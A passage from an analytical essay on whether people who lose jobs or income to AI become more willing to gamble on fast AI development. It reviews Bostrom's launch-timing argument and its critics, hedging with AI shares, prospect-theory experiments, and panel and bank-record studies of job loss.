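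or zero if the formula gives a negative number. Waiting pays while a year of safety work removes more risk than a year of ordinary deaths adds. With a starting risk of 20% that falls by a tenth each year, Bostrom's best wait is eight months, and with a starting risk of 50% it is 9.4 years. Valuing the distant future less, at a discount rate of 3% a year, lengthens the eight months to 2.6 years.

*Guys I might be an e/acc*, a post on the forum LessWrong whose title refers to the movement for accelerating AI, illustrates the same trade-off with a simpler calculation. It assumes that safe AI would end death and that a ten-year pause would halve the risk of extinction from 10% to 5%. About 60 million people die each year, so the pause would lead to 600 million deaths that safe AI would have prevented. Halving the risk would save 400 million lives in expectation, 200 million fewer than the pause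 would lose. Each percentage point of extinction risk represents 80 million expected deaths, so the pause would break even if it cut the risk by 7.5 points. Nobody can estimate the effect of a pause precisely enough to distinguish a 7.5-point cut from a 5-point one.

Bostrom also argues that people who are old, sick, poor or miserable should, other things equal, prefer an earlier launch. They have less to lose and more to gain, and the old and sick may not live to see a safer launch. In his 20-year example, a person whose life would also become twice as good could accept a 67% risk instead of 33%. Applying his formula to a starting risk of 50% that falls by a tenth each year gives a best wait of 4.3 years for someone with 20 years to live and 12.7 years for someone with 60. On his argument, a society that gives extra weight to the worst-off should therefore move faster than one that weighs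 everybody equally.

Bostrom uses "should" here in the sense of narrow self-interest, and he isn't predicting what poor people will say in a poll. He notes that they may have different beliefs about the risk, or care about a grandchild who has time to wait. He also leaves out who would get the benefits. If only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires lived 1,400 years, average life expectancy would rise by less than five hours.

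For a displaced worker, though, an uncertain chance of a very long life may matter more than an uncertain share of income. If she thinks she has a one-in-ten chance of getting the treatment and otherwise has 40 years left, her life expectancy after a successful launch is 176 years, and the simple calculation lets her accept a 77% risk of catastrophe. Even a one-in-a-hundred chance would justify a 25% risk. This calculation values every extra year equally, which most people don't. Bostrom points out that few would flip a coin between doubling their remaining life and dying on the spot. When he adjusts for this, the optimal delays before launch get longer, but the overall pattern stays the same.

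His practical advice is less hasty than the 97% figure suggests. He would move quickly until AI with general human-level abilities exists, then pause for months or a few years before full deployment, because researchers can make a system safe more quickly once they can study the real one. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth." He also thinks a badly run pause could backfire, for example by pushing the work into secret or military programs or becoming a permanent ban.

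### Future people, safer routes and consent

The patient in Bostrom's analogy could die on the operating table and be survived by her children, but if superintelligence kills everyone, there are no later generations. In the LessWrong discussion of his paper, Jan Kulveit objected that existing people want their children to have happy lives and don't want the world to end, and that counting years of life misses this. Oliver Habryka argued that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have staked humanity's survival on a slim chance of immortality. Bostrom answered that he was working out one component of a fuller moral view. He added that governments behave more as if they cared about current citizens than about everyone who might ever live.

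Even limited concern for future generations is enough to change the result. Another participant reran Bostrom's basic model, assuming that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. With a 20% starting risk, the launch moved from eight months away to 11 years away, and people still expected to live about 1,000 years. The launch can move this far because life expectancy hardly changes for years on either side of the best date. The delay would harm some people more than others, however. Someone with 20 years left, facing a constant yearly risk of dying, has roughly a 40% chance of dying before the 11 years are up.

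The gamble is also less attractive if ordinary biotechnology might extend life without it. Critics asked why Bostrom gave no probability of that happening within a few decades. He agreed that such a breakthrough could justify waiting much longer, perhaps 50 years, and he modeled a sudden fall in death rates. But he considered progress so far slow.

The same point applies to income, where safer routes exist. A displaced worker with an income of 0.7 accepts up to an 11.4% risk for a doubling to 1.4 if her only alternative is to stay where she is. If wage insurance or a good new job would bring her back to 1 without risk, the most she accepts for reaching 1.4 falls to 4.5%. Much of her willingness to gamble would come from having no better alternative.

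The hardest objection to answer seems to be about consent. The heart patient risks her own life, while a displaced worker who backs fast AI also risks her neighbor's. The worker would accept a 10% risk of catastrophe for a doubling of her income, but the average earner next door would accept at most 7.7%, and someone who expects no benefit from AI would accept no risk. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds the same conflict between the technology's builders and everyone else. It predicts that selfish builders who value their own survival will take bigger gambles than would be good for humanity.

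The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström illustrates the point with a taxi ride in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025). A family is approaching a bridge that has begun to lift, and the driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would refuse. The example is loaded, since five minutes is a trivial gain and Bostrom's patient is dying, but even a passenger on her way to the hospital would have to ask the others. In *Full speed ahead!*, a reply to Bostrom, Häggström concedes that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban, and asks instead for the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population. Bostrom has responded to this kind of criticism by saying that an analysis of the trade-offs can inform a decision whoever makes it.

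A displaced worker's limit of 11.4% is the risk she would accept for herself, not necessarily the risk she would impose on people who haven't consented. If she cares about her neighbor, or thinks she has no right to gamble with his life, she may favor caution in politics even if she buys lottery tickets every week. Considering consent doesn't determine how much risk is too much.

### Hedging against AI

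A threatened worker can also put money on AI without wanting it to succeed. Suppose she will earn $40,000 next year if AI stalls and $28,000 if it takes off. She buys AI shares that would lose $4,000 if AI stalls and gain $6,000 if it takes off, so she would end up with either $36,000 or $34,000. The shares are volatile, but they reduce her overall risk because they act as a hedge, a bet that pays off when something else goes wrong. The same shares would add risk for a civil servant with a secure job, so buying them would be a gamble.

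Andrew Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, outlined *Hedging the Singularity* (2026) and had AI agents write it. In its model, each sudden leap in AI raises total consumption by half but halves the share that goes to ordinary households, so their consumption falls by a quarter, while AI firms' dividends grow faster than the economy. Households therefore pay extra for AI shares as insurance. With a 1% yearly chance of such a leap, those shares sell for roughly twice as much per dollar of dividends as others. The insurance is only partial, because founders and early investors hold much of the most valuable equity and ordinary people can't buy it.

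Chen's paper also explains opposition to AI without assuming any change in risk preferences. Households that can't insure themselves against displacement may rationally want to block AI, even when its good outcomes are more likely than its bad ones. Chen warns in the preface that this result holds only if one ignores the risk of extinction. Even with that condition, the result matters for precarious workers, because people living from paycheck to paycheck have no savings to buy shares in AI firms. Wider ownership of those firms, or a believable promise of public payments, might reduce their opposition to fast development by giving them a share of the gains.

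No portfolio protects against extinction, because shares pay nothing if everyone is dead. In the model, a higher chance of extinction therefore shrinks the premium investors pay for AI stocks. A worker could sensibly hedge against losing her job and still support a pause for fear of catastrophe.

A worker in an occupation exposed to AI might buy volatile technology stocks to insure against what she would lose if AI succeeds. A researcher who looks only at brokerage records might count this as risk-taking, because the records don't show how large that loss would be. If she buys enough shares to more than offset the loss, she would come out ahead when AI takes off, and her purchase would be a bet on AI.

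## What controlled experiments show

Experiments let researchers tell a gamble from a hedge, which brokerage records don't, because the researchers set the odds and know what else is at stake. They can also choose at random who suffers a loss. If the people who lost then gamble more than the others, the likely cause is the loss rather than some trait common among people who lose jobs. But the losses have to be small and brief.

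### Choosing between two losses

In 1979 Kahneman and Tversky asked people to choose between losing 3,000 for certain and taking an 80% chance of losing 4,000. The gamble loses 3,200 on average, but 92% of the 95 people took it, according to *The Role of Time in Making Risky Decisions* (2015). When the same sums were gains, most people chose the certain 3,000. Psychologists call this reversal the reflection effect, and it is why prospect theory predicts that people will take risks after losing a job.

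In *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk*, Ruggeri and colleagues (2020) gave 17 problems from the 1979 study to 4,098 people in 19 countries. The original results held for 94% of the problems, though 77% of the effects were smaller. The reflection effect was the least reliable finding. The team tested it with five pairs of problems in each country, and it appeared in 73% of those tests.

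The failures followed a pattern. The effect appeared in all 19 countries when people chose between a certain loss of 3,000 and a likely loss of 4,000, but in only three when they chose between a 20% chance of losing 4,000 and a 25% chance of losing 3,000. This was mostly because people had no clear preference between the two options, whether the sums were gains or losses. The other two unreliable pairs involved chances of one or two in a thousand. A displaced worker whose lower income is already certain faces a choice much more like the first one, where the effect appeared in every country.

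Critics question how much group averages can prove. According to the commentary *Replications will not help*, individuals usually show little more than half of the patterns that prospect theory predicts, and simulations have reproduced the group results using quite different psychological mechanisms. In *Reflecting on reflection*, Oliver (2021) reran his earlier tests, accounting for how strongly each person liked or disliked risk. The results were broadly consistent with the reflection effect, for both money and years of life. People facing losses will therefore probably gamble more on average than people facing gains, but the average doesn't predict what any one worker will do.

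A change of wording alone can make people more willing to gamble. In another of Tversky and Kahneman's problems, a disease threatens 600 people. One program saves 200 of them for certain, and the other has a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. Only 28% chose the gamble when the options described lives saved, but 78% did when they described deaths. *The Online Laboratory* (2010) repeated the problem with online workers and found a smaller gap, 31% against 59%. *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a dataset on more than 2,000 people, also found the effect, both in the first test and in a repeat.

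### Gambling after a loss

These people were choosing between losses that hadn't happened yet, whereas a laid-off worker has already suffered hers. In *Gambling with the House Money and Trying to Break Even* (1990), Thaler and Johnson used real money to study the choices people make after a loss. According to the summary in *Effects of surrounding positive and negative experiences on risk taking*, people mostly became more careful, but they were especially attracted to gambles that could win back what they had lost. Thaler and Johnson called this the break-even effect. It suggests that a worker who used to earn $60,000 might be drawn to a risky job that could pay $60,000 again, yet turn down an equally fair bet on a few hundred dollars.

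Other studies had conflicting results on whether losses make people bolder or more cautious. Imas (2016), in *The Realization Effect*, argued that the effect depends on whether the loss has been settled. In his experiments, people took less risk after handing over the money they had lost, and more risk when they had not yet paid the same loss.

Merkle, Müller-Dethard and Weber (2020), in *Closing a mental account*, repeated Imas's (2016) main experiment with 203 people in Germany. Each received an envelope containing €8 and could bet up to €2 on each of four rolls of a die. If a participant's number came up, the bet paid seven times the stake, so each euro bet returned about €1.17 on average. After the third roll, half the participants settled up, and those who were behind handed back their losses from the envelope. The others only saw their total on a screen.

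Imas found that people who lost all three rolls cut their next bet by 15 cents if they had settled the loss and raised it by 23 cents if they hadn't. Merkle and colleagues found a cut of 12 cents and a rise of 4 cents, a gap less than half the original that could easily have been chance. They confirmed that people tend to be careful after a settled loss but didn't find that people chase unsettled ones. In two more experiments, with 304 participants and lotteries that had no long-shot prize, settling made no significant difference. Nielsen (2019), in *Dynamic risk preferences under realized and paper outcomes*, also found that people took less risk after a loss. Settling the loss made little difference when the gambles carried a small chance of a large loss.

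A lost job looks like a settled loss because the pay has stopped, so these results suggest that people who lose their jobs would be cautious. But a worker who expects her old employer to call her back may still think she can undo the loss. Someone who only fears that AI will take her job hasn't lost anything yet, even on paper.

### Losing the ability to earn

Losing a bet is still quite different from losing a source of income. In *The effect of job loss on risky financial decision-making*, Hirshman, Sussman and colleagues (2024) report two online experiments that came closer to job loss. They also analyzed a survey and bank records covering real job losses, but only in the experiments could they assign losses at random.

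The job in the first experiment was an 80-round game. In each round, participants saw two geometric figures and picked the one they thought was worth more points. The figures were worth 36, 40, 50 and 54 points on average, which participants had to learn from experience. Every 100 points earned a bonus of one cent, on top of a fixed payment of $1. The researchers warned everyone at the start that they might lose the ability to earn more. Half of them lost it after round 40 but had to keep playing to receive the dollar. At the end, each person could keep the bonus or gamble it on an even chance of doubling it or losing it all.

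In the first experiment, which had 201 participants, 49.5% of those who lost their earning power gambled, compared with 27% of the control group, who earned throughout. The gap was similar in a second experiment with 1,202 people, at 42% against 22%. That experiment added a group that stopped earning halfway but received a lump sum equal to what people typically earned in the second half, much like unemployment insurance. Another new group kept earning at half the rate.

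A reference point can explain the basic result. Expected utility theory and the desperation threshold cannot, because 20 cents doesn't affect anyone's living standards or ability to pay the rent. Judging by the point values, a full session paid about 40 cents. If that is what people expected, those who had lost their earning power were in the same position as the worker earning $40,000, but in cents instead of thousands of dollars. They could accept a certain shortfall of 20 cents or take an even chance of falling 40 cents short or not falling short at all. The table applies Tversky and Kahneman's formula to all four groups, leaving out probability weighting and assuming that the lump sum was part of the bonus at stake.

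| Group | Approximate bonus | Score for keeping it | Score for gambling | Share who gambled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earned throughout | 40 cents | 0 | −16.1 | 22% |
| Stopped earning, no compensation | 20 cents | −31.4 | −28.9 | 42% |
| Stopped earning, lump sum | 40 cents | 0 | −16.1 | 28% |
| Second half at half pay | 30 cents | −17.1 | −21.9 | 25% |

Prospect theory correctly predicts that the uncompensated group will gamble most and that a lump sum will remove most of the temptation. It does less well with the half-pay group. Under the theory, gambling scores only 4.8 points below keeping the bonus for this group, compared with 16.1 points below for the control group, so the half-pay group should have gambled more often than the control group. The difference in how often they gambled was well within chance. Hirshman and colleagues suggest that people who keep earning may still see themselves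 as gaining, even at a lower rate. Alternatively, 40 rounds at half pay may have lowered their expectations.

Both explanations imply that someone who moves from a $60,000 job into steady work at $40,000 may not become more willing to gamble. The effect would be largest among people who have lost their income without replacing it. Hirshman and colleagues similarly recommend studying ways to keep people employed, perhaps with shorter hours or lower pay.

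The lump-sum group still gambled slightly more than the control group, though the difference was only marginally significant. If the difference is real, money may not fully explain the gambling. People who stopped earning also had to work through 40 more rounds for no extra pay, and some may have gambled out of irritation or boredom.

People who had stopped earning also had only half as much to lose, and because it is easier to gamble 20 cents than 40, they might have bet more often even if the loss itself had no effect on them. The half-pay group is partial evidence against this explanation, since it also had less at stake and gambled about as often as the control group. As a stronger test, Hirshman and colleagues asked everybody the same hypothetical question, reported in *Supplementary materials for The Effect of Job Loss on Risky Financial Decision-Making*. Participants imagined winning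 $100,000 and chose how much to put into an investment with equal odds of doubling or losing half its value.

In the first experiment, the control group invested about $43,000 on average, and those who had lost their earning power invested about $8,000 more. In the second, the gap was about $5,000, and the lump-sum and half-pay groups invested almost the same as the control group. The smaller stake therefore can't be the whole explanation. But these gaps are 19% and 13% of what the control group invested, while in the real gamble the loss nearly doubled the number of people who bet. The smaller stake may explain part of that larger effect, and so may the break-even effect, because doubling 20 cents would have given people almost exactly what they had expected to earn.

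### Falling short of a requirement

In 2001, Pietras and Hackenberg created a desperation threshold in the laboratory. Three American adults pressed buttons for points and earned money only if they collected a minimum number in each block of trials. One button always gave the same number of points, while the other gave a varying number. Participants preferred the steady button when it would get them to the minimum and switched to the variable one when it wouldn't. In a 2006 study, Pietras and colleagues gave eight adults a choice between working alone, which was risky, and pooling points with a partner. Participants pooled when that improved their chance of reaching the minimum and worked alone when it didn't.

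In a 2010 experiment by Mishra and Lalumière, 115 Canadian students faced a problem like the hungry bird's in winter. They picked apples in a computer game and needed enough to "survive the week" and earn $2. The trees yielded the same number of apples on average, but some trees' yields varied much more than others'. The more likely a low-variance tree was to leave students short, the more often they chose a high-variance one.

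Du Buisson de Courson lists nine such studies and finds their results almost entirely consistent. In most of them the same person switches between caution and risk as the requirement changes, so personality differences can't explain the change. However, the five studies by Pietras and her collaborators had at most 47 participants in total, and Du Buisson de Courson warns that his informal search probably favored results that fit the model.

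A larger problem is that the experimenters built the threshold into the payments. When participants earn nothing unless they reach a minimum, gambling to reach it is the best way to earn money, and even a very cautious person who understood the rules would do it. The experiments show that people respond sensibly to a threshold they can see, but not where a household's threshold lies or whether most displaced workers ever fall below one.

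People may also care about falling behind others. In a 2007 study of 235 American students by Deditius-Island and colleagues, a computer kept some students behind an invented competitor throughout the experiment. Among the students who were behind, men preferred the riskier option but women didn't.

### Applying the results to displaced workers

Participants could lose at most €8 in Merkle and colleagues' experiments, and Hirshman and colleagues' participants bet cents. People generally become more cautious as stakes rise, and Holt and Laury found in 2002 that this change is greater with real money than with imaginary money. Answers about an imaginary $100,000 may therefore overstate how freely people would gamble with real savings. The experimenters also supplied the money in these studies, and *Windfall Gains and House Money* reports that easily acquired money, such as a fee for showing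 up, makes people more tolerant of risk. That affects the comparison groups too, so it doesn't explain the differences between groups, but a laid-off worker deciding what to do with her last $5,000 will probably be more cautious.

The short duration of the loss is a more serious limitation. Hirshman and colleagues' participants lost their income for 40 rounds of a game, while a real job loss can last for years. Theories differ on whether people grow bolder or more careful over that time, and an experiment that lasts minutes can't settle the question. Hirshman and colleagues say they don't know how people adjust over time, or whether people compare their income with their own past income or with other people's.

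The experimenters also usually told people the odds or let them learn the odds by playing, whereas nobody knows the odds for transformative AI. Rode and colleagues found in 1999 that people accepted unknown odds more readily when they were below a level they needed to reach, which suggests that uncertainty might not put off someone who is desperate. For three of the four items that participants in *Twin-2K-500* rated, those who saw greater benefits also saw smaller risks, so a displaced worker who expects AI to improve her life may also think it safer.

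In most of these studies, the bet affected only the person who made it. The disease problem is an exception because people were choosing for 600 strangers, but the choice was hypothetical and did not involve their own finances. In a 2023 experiment by Radkani and colleagues, players could work alone, cooperate or steal points from one another, and they stole more when they were below the minimum needed for a cash bonus. This shows that need can make people more willing to harm others for their own benefit. Someone who backs fast AI development may instead think the gamble is good for everybody, including the people who would share the risk.

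Researchers could adapt Hirshman and colleagues' game for groups to test whether a loss makes people more willing to gamble with other people's money as well as their own. Some members would lose their ability to earn, and then the whole group would vote on whether to stake everyone's bonus on a single coin flip. Researchers would then compare the votes with the same people's private bets.

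## What records and panel surveys show about people who lost work or income

Experiments can't take away someone's job for a year, so researchers study the effects of lasting losses by following people who really lost work. Two of the most detailed studies had opposite results. Americans who lost a job in the Covid-19 pandemic chose more gambles and bought more lottery tickets than people who kept theirs. Germans whose workplaces closed said they had become less willing to take risks, and the change began before their jobs ended.

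### Gambling after pandemic job losses

In addition to running online games, Hirshman and colleagues analyzed a survey of 37,854 Americans from the first year of the pandemic. About 19% said they had lost a job because of the pandemic. Respondents made nine hypothetical choices between a certain $50 and a chance of winning $100 that fell from 90% to 10%. People who had lost jobs chose the gamble 3.23 times on average, compared with 2.72 times for people who had kept theirs. Those who had lost jobs also reported buying more lottery tickets in the previous week, 1.58 against 0.80. After adjusting for age, gender, education, social status and whether people were looking for work, the gaps were 0.47 gambles and 0.93 tickets.

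A 60% chance of $100 is worth $60 on average, so someone who cared only about the average payoff would take the first four gambles and be indifferent to the fifth. Even the people who had lost jobs turned down some bets that favored them, though fewer than other people did. The lottery tickets are better evidence of a taste for long shots, since they usually cost more than they return.

Each person was surveyed only once, so the data can't show whether the job losers had always gambled more. Careless answers may also have inflated the gap. About 15% of respondents contradicted themselves across three questions about whether they had lost a job, and Hirshman and colleagues dropped them from the main analysis. But each question had only one answer that meant "I kept my job," while one of them offered seven lengths of time since the loss. Someone clicking at random was therefore far more likely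 to pass the check as a job loser than as a person who had kept a job, and would probably report several lottery tickets, on a scale that ran up to "more than 10." In the first two rounds of the analysis, dropping people whose choices between gambles made no sense cut the estimated effect by about a third, according to the paper's supplement, though a clear gap remained.

Bank records avoid both problems because they track the same people's spending over time. Hirshman and colleagues studied about 404,000 customers of a large Australian bank, most of whom had lost a salary in 2020. They made three comparisons at once: spending before and after the loss, customers who lost a salary and those who didn't, and gambling and ordinary shopping (department stores, clothes, digital media and music stores). The argument is that if job loss makes people poorer without changing their attitude to risk,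 gambling should fall as much as other spending.

Gambling fell less than shopping. Hirshman and colleagues calculate that the difference offset 55% of the drop in the likelihood of spending anything and 38% of the drop in the amount. Gambling still fell, however, and it was less common than shopping to begin with. The table uses their published coefficients to compare each change with what people did before losing their jobs.

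| Among customers who lost a salary | Ordinary shopping, average category | Gambling |
|---|---|---|
| Share who spent anything in a month, before | 24.5% | 13.1% |
| Change after the loss | −3.4 points | −1.6 points |
| Change as a proportion | −14% | −12% |
| Average monthly spending, before | A$12.25 | A$9.05 |
| Change after the loss | −A$1.93 | −A$1.20 |
| Change as a proportion | −16% | −13% |

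Relative to its earlier level, gambling fell only slightly less than shopping did. The difference is probably real, since an analysis based on odds also found a smaller fall for gambling. But it is weak evidence about heavy gamblers, because the main analysis capped unusually large amounts, which brought average gambling down from about A$67 a month to roughly A$9. The difference in spending stopped being statistically significant when Hirshman and colleagues raised the cap.

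Hirshman and colleagues interpret the result as greater risk-taking that partly made up for lower income. Habit could produce the same pattern, because a regular gambler may find it easier to cut back on clothes than on betting. The bank had no record of layoffs, so they dated a job loss to the first month without a salary deposit, which would also include people who retired, took unpaid leave or moved their pay to another bank.

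### Caution among German workers

The German Socio-Economic Panel interviews roughly 20,000 people every year. It asks them to rate their willingness to take risks from 0 to 10. Hetschko and Preuss used the answers from 2004 to 2013 to compare 239 employees whose workplace closed with 37,461 observations of employees who kept their jobs.

They focused on workplace closures because a worker's own behavior can lead to other kinds of dismissal. In the panel, employees who called themselves risk-takers were more likely to be dismissed later, but no more likely to see their workplace close. Losing a job to a closure is therefore closer to losing one at random, as in an experiment.

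Between the interview about two years before the closure and the first one after it, the average rating fell by 0.39 points among those who lost their jobs and by 0.09 among the others. After adjusting for differences in their jobs, households and other life events, the gap was 0.33 points. That is small on a scale of 0 to 10, and the margin of error ranges from almost zero to about 0.6 points. Hetschko and Preuss estimate that a man who lost his job this way would be about 3.5% less likely to invest in shares.

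Nearly all of the fall in willingness to take risks had happened by the last interview before the job ended, when many employees could presumably see trouble coming. The fall had disappeared one to two years after the closure. This timing fits the background-risk account but fits prospect theory poorly, because a worker who still has her full salary hasn't yet lost income.

Better-paid workers lowered their ratings more, as Hetschko and Preuss had predicted. They estimate that someone who had earned €10 an hour would lower the rating by about 0.2 points, and someone who had earned €25 by about 0.7.

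Ratings fell the most among the 133 of the 239 who had new regular jobs by the next interview, and did not fall among the 66 who were still unemployed. Hetschko and Preuss suspect that people who became cautious took the first acceptable offer, while people who hadn't changed held out for a better one. Consistent with this, a one-point larger fall was associated with about half a month less unemployment. But long unemployment could also make people less cautious, and 66 people are too few to tell which explanation is right.

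### Explanations for the difference

The results may differ because the surveys asked different questions. The Germans described their attitude to risk in general, whereas the Americans chose between specific bets and counted lottery tickets. A laid-off engineer might honestly call herself more cautious, because she is thinking of her mortgage and her career, and still spend $4 on a lottery ticket. But the wording can't be the whole explanation, because people can also become more careful about specific bets. In a monthly survey of French and British adults, Nettle, Chevallier and colleagues found that people chose fewer hypothetical gambles when their income fell relative to their bills.

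Safety nets seem a weaker explanation. Better benefits in Germany could have left workers less tempted to gamble, just as a lump sum reduced gambling in Hirshman and colleagues' experiment. But benefits in the United States were unusually generous in 2020. Many Americans received more in unemployment benefits than they had earned at work, according to a FiveThirtyEight article that Hirshman and colleagues cite. None of these studies compares similar workers under different benefit rules.

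Time since the loss could matter more, because the American survey reached many people within weeks of their loss, while the Germans answered six months after theirs on average. Among the Americans, risk-taking was highest one to two weeks after the loss and lower among people who had lost their jobs longer ago, whether or not they had found new work or received benefits. Prospect theory predicts this kind of fading. Yearly interviews would mostly miss an increase in risk-taking that lasted only a few weeks.

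Combining the two studies would give an odd but possible sequence of caution while the threat builds, boldness just after the job ends, then caution again. Americans in their first week without a job took fewer risks than those a week or so further on, so the boldness may take time to develop. The evidence that it later fades is weak, though. Hirshman and colleagues compared different people at different times after the loss, and their calculation appears to place people who never lost a job at the far end of the same scale. Part of the downward slope would then only reflect the gap between people who had lost jobs and people who hadn't.

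The losses also differed. A German factory usually shows signs of trouble before it closes, whereas the pandemic shut down American restaurants and shops within days. Kőszegi and Rabin's model predicts more gambling after a sudden loss. Many of the American jobs also came back. On average, people who had returned to work took 0.24 more gambles and bought half a lottery ticket more than those still unemployed, and people rehired by their old employers bought most of the extra tickets. They were the least desperate, so the threshold model can't easily explain why they bought the most. They may have seen the loss as temporary all along, or they may have had cash from benefits and back pay.

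The results may also depend on who loses a job. When Hetschko and Preuss counted every dismissal instead of closures alone, the caution among German workers no longer appeared. A 2012 study by Claudia Sahm similarly found that older Americans who were dismissed hadn't changed their attitude to risk. If bold people are more likely to be fired, a survey that questions people once will find more boldness among the jobless even if losing work didn't change them. Pandemic layoffs had less to do with individual conduct, so this problem is smaller, but still present, in the study by Hirshman and colleagues.

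Selection and the kind of loss probably explain more of the disagreement than national safety nets do. The German study is better designed, but its sample is small and its estimate is barely distinguishable from zero. The American survey is large, but it compares people who may have differed all along. Neither supports a general claim that losing a job makes people reckless.

In the American survey, people who had lost jobs were also more willing to eat in a half-full restaurant, get a haircut or go to a ten-person birthday party. In the first two rounds, this held after Hirshman and colleagues allowed for political affiliation and for how likely people thought they were to catch the virus. These activities put other people at risk as well as oneself, so choosing them is a little more like backing a dangerous technology than buying a lottery ticket is. But someone who has been stuck at home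 without work has other reasons to go to a party.

### Poverty and the spread of risk-taking

The desperation threshold model predicts that people's willingness to take risks can diverge even when the average stays the same. Du Buisson de Courson and two colleagues tested this with the same survey, which followed 472 French and British adults for a year from September 2022. Each month, participants made seven choices between a 50% chance of €800 and a guaranteed sum, which rose from €100 to €700 across the choices. On average, they chose the gamble 2.31 times.

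The researchers measured household income relative to unavoidable costs such as rent and energy, and also asked people to estimate their own risk of becoming destitute or losing a suitable home or job. They call the second measure subjective resources, but it is very close to precarity, since it records how insecure people feel rather than how much money they have.

Risk-taking followed the predicted V shape only when compared with how secure people felt. When compared with income and costs, people who had less took fewer risks. As felt security fell, risk-taking fell gently, then rose steeply among the least secure. Only about 4% of responses, fewer than 200, were on the steep side of the turning point, and a smooth curve described the data no better than a straight line. The V shape therefore depends on a small group and on one statistical method, though it held when the researchers tried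 a turning point that put 11% of responses on the steep side.

The evidence that poorer people differ more from one another is much stronger.

| Responses | Average gambles chosen | Chose no gambles | Chose five or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 2.31 | 17.4% | 6% |
| Lowest 5% by income relative to costs | 1.94 | 34.7% | 8.4% |
| Lowest 5% by felt security | 2.29 | 23.7% | 12% |

Anyone who chose five or more gambles must have preferred an even chance of €800, worth €400 on average, to a larger certain sum. The people who felt least secure were twice as likely as people overall to choose that many. They were also more likely to refuse every gamble, so their average was almost the same as the overall average.

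The poorest people contradicted themselves no more often than others, so greater confusion about the questions doesn't explain their answers. They also didn't give extreme answers to everything. On a similar set of questions about waiting for money, those who felt least secure were more likely to be very impatient but not more likely to be very patient.

The survey can't show that insecurity causes the spread, because taking bad risks or refusing good ones may itself make or keep people poor. Akesaka and colleagues found that older Americans who depended heavily on Social Security were willing to take more risks shortly before their checks arrived than at other times. A fixed personality can't explain this, because the same people's willingness to take risks changed with the date.

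None of this evidence follows workers through a job loss. But it suggests that if displacement leaves some households able to pay their bills and others not, most would refuse risks they once accepted, and a minority would accept terrible ones. That minority matters a great deal for gambling addiction or crime, but less in an opinion poll, where the cautious group outnumbers it.

### Giving up on a home

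Seung Hyeong Lee of Northwestern University and Younggeun Yoo of the University of Chicago studied young Americans who can no longer expect to own a home, though they may not have lost anything they already had. In their lifetime model of saving and spending, people born in the 1990s will reach retirement with a homeownership rate about 9.6 percentage points below their parents' generation's, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Some second-order effects of unaffordable housing* (2025). As households in the model lose hope of buying, they spend more of their wealth, work less hard and invest in riskier assets.

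Lee and Yoo found the same habits among actual renters with little wealth. Between 4% and 6% of renters worth less than $300,000 admitted to putting little effort into their work, twice the rate among homeowners (Fortune, 2025). Below that level of wealth, renters were also more likely than owners to hold cryptocurrency, but the gap was smaller above it. Lee and Yoo suggest that renters who still hope to buy protect their savings, while those who have given up "may perceive they have less to lose" (quoted in Moneywise). The comparison can't rule out that people who dislike saving end up both renting and speculating.

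The best evidence that these hopes affect risk-taking comes from South Korea. *Gambling for Goals* (Arkolakis, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) links records from a credit bureau, a phone company and a credit card company, and uses visits to cryptocurrency apps as a sign of interest in risky investment. Its model updates a 1948 idea from the economists Milton Friedman and Leonard Savage. The model assumes that people want something they can't buy in part, such as a home, and that getting it brings a jump in well-being.

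In their illustration, a home costs $200,000, owning it adds 1 to utility, and spending in each of two periods adds its natural logarithm. If people can choose any fair gamble, those with more than $600,000 buy the home without gambling, those with less than $400,000 neither buy nor gamble, and everyone in between gambles. A person with $500,000 spends $200,000 now and stakes the other $300,000 on an even chance of ending up with $400,000 or $200,000. The $400,000 would cover the home and another $200,000 of spending. A person with $410,000 also spends $200,000 now, but then has only a 5% chance of reaching $400,000.

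A loss can therefore make people more or less willing to gamble. Someone who falls from $620,000 to $520,000 starts to gamble, and someone who falls from $420,000 to $380,000 stops. The curve is similar to the curve for the desperation threshold, except that this threshold is a level people aspire to. It may lie far above basic needs, so a worker who has never been near eviction could still be below it.

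Arkolakis and colleagues tested this on 474,227 Koreans who had steady work in the first half of 2021. Those who became unemployed over the following year were 1.7 percentage points more likely to take up cryptocurrency apps than similar people who stayed in work, an increase of about 6% over the earlier level. Heavy use rose by about 8%. Visits to stock-trading apps rose less, and other apps showed little change, so the unemployed weren't just spending more time on their phones. As the model predicts, the increase in cryptocurrency app use came almost entirely from new users.

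This is closer to a real rise in risk-taking than the Australian result, where gambling fell. But visiting an app doesn't necessarily mean placing a bet. In a linked survey, 75% of heavy users owned cryptocurrency, as did 25% of people who didn't use the apps. The comparison also wasn't limited to workplace closures, so some people may have left their jobs for reasons related to their investments.

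Korea's housing lottery gives a cleaner test of the opposite change, in which a goal suddenly comes within reach. The lottery allocates the right to buy new apartments at regulated prices, typically about 20% below market value. Arkolakis and colleagues identified 1,347 likely winners and compared them with people who would win later. Ten months after the winners could sign their contracts, their visits to cryptocurrency apps had fallen by about 21%, and the drop was largest around Seoul, where homes are least affordable. The averages for the whole period were only moderately significant. Financing a home might have left winners with less money for speculation, but winners outside the Seoul area also had to finance one and didn't cut back.

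This suggests that, for a displaced worker, losing a plan for the future could matter as much as losing a wage. A 28-year-old who can no longer save for a home might turn to cryptocurrency even if they can still pay every bill on time.

### Growing up in a recession

Bad times can affect young people for decades, and the longest-running studies find that they become more cautious. In 2011, Ulrike Malmendier and Stefan Nagel found that Americans who had lived through financial hardship early in life invested more conservatively later. Shigeoka (2019) points out in *Long-Term Consequences of Growing up in a Recession on Risk Preferences* that most of this effect came from their beliefs. People who had seen markets collapse expected worse returns, so they could avoid shares without disliking risk more than others did.

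Shigeoka tried to measure dislike of risk directly, using a Japanese survey from 2005 to 2011 that asked people to choose between two jobs with the same duties. One paid 5% more than their current monthly income, and the other had an even chance of doubling their current income or cutting it by 30%. He then checked whether each man had lived through a local downturn among the worst tenth on record between the ages of 18 and 21.

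Men who had lived through a downturn when they were young were more risk averse as adults, by about 0.2 standard deviations, and the difference lasted into their 30s and 40s. They were also up to 30% less likely to be self-employed and stayed with their employers longer. Downturns at other ages had no such effect, and the effect was as large for high school graduates as for college graduates. Shigeoka left women out because many fewer of them had jobs.

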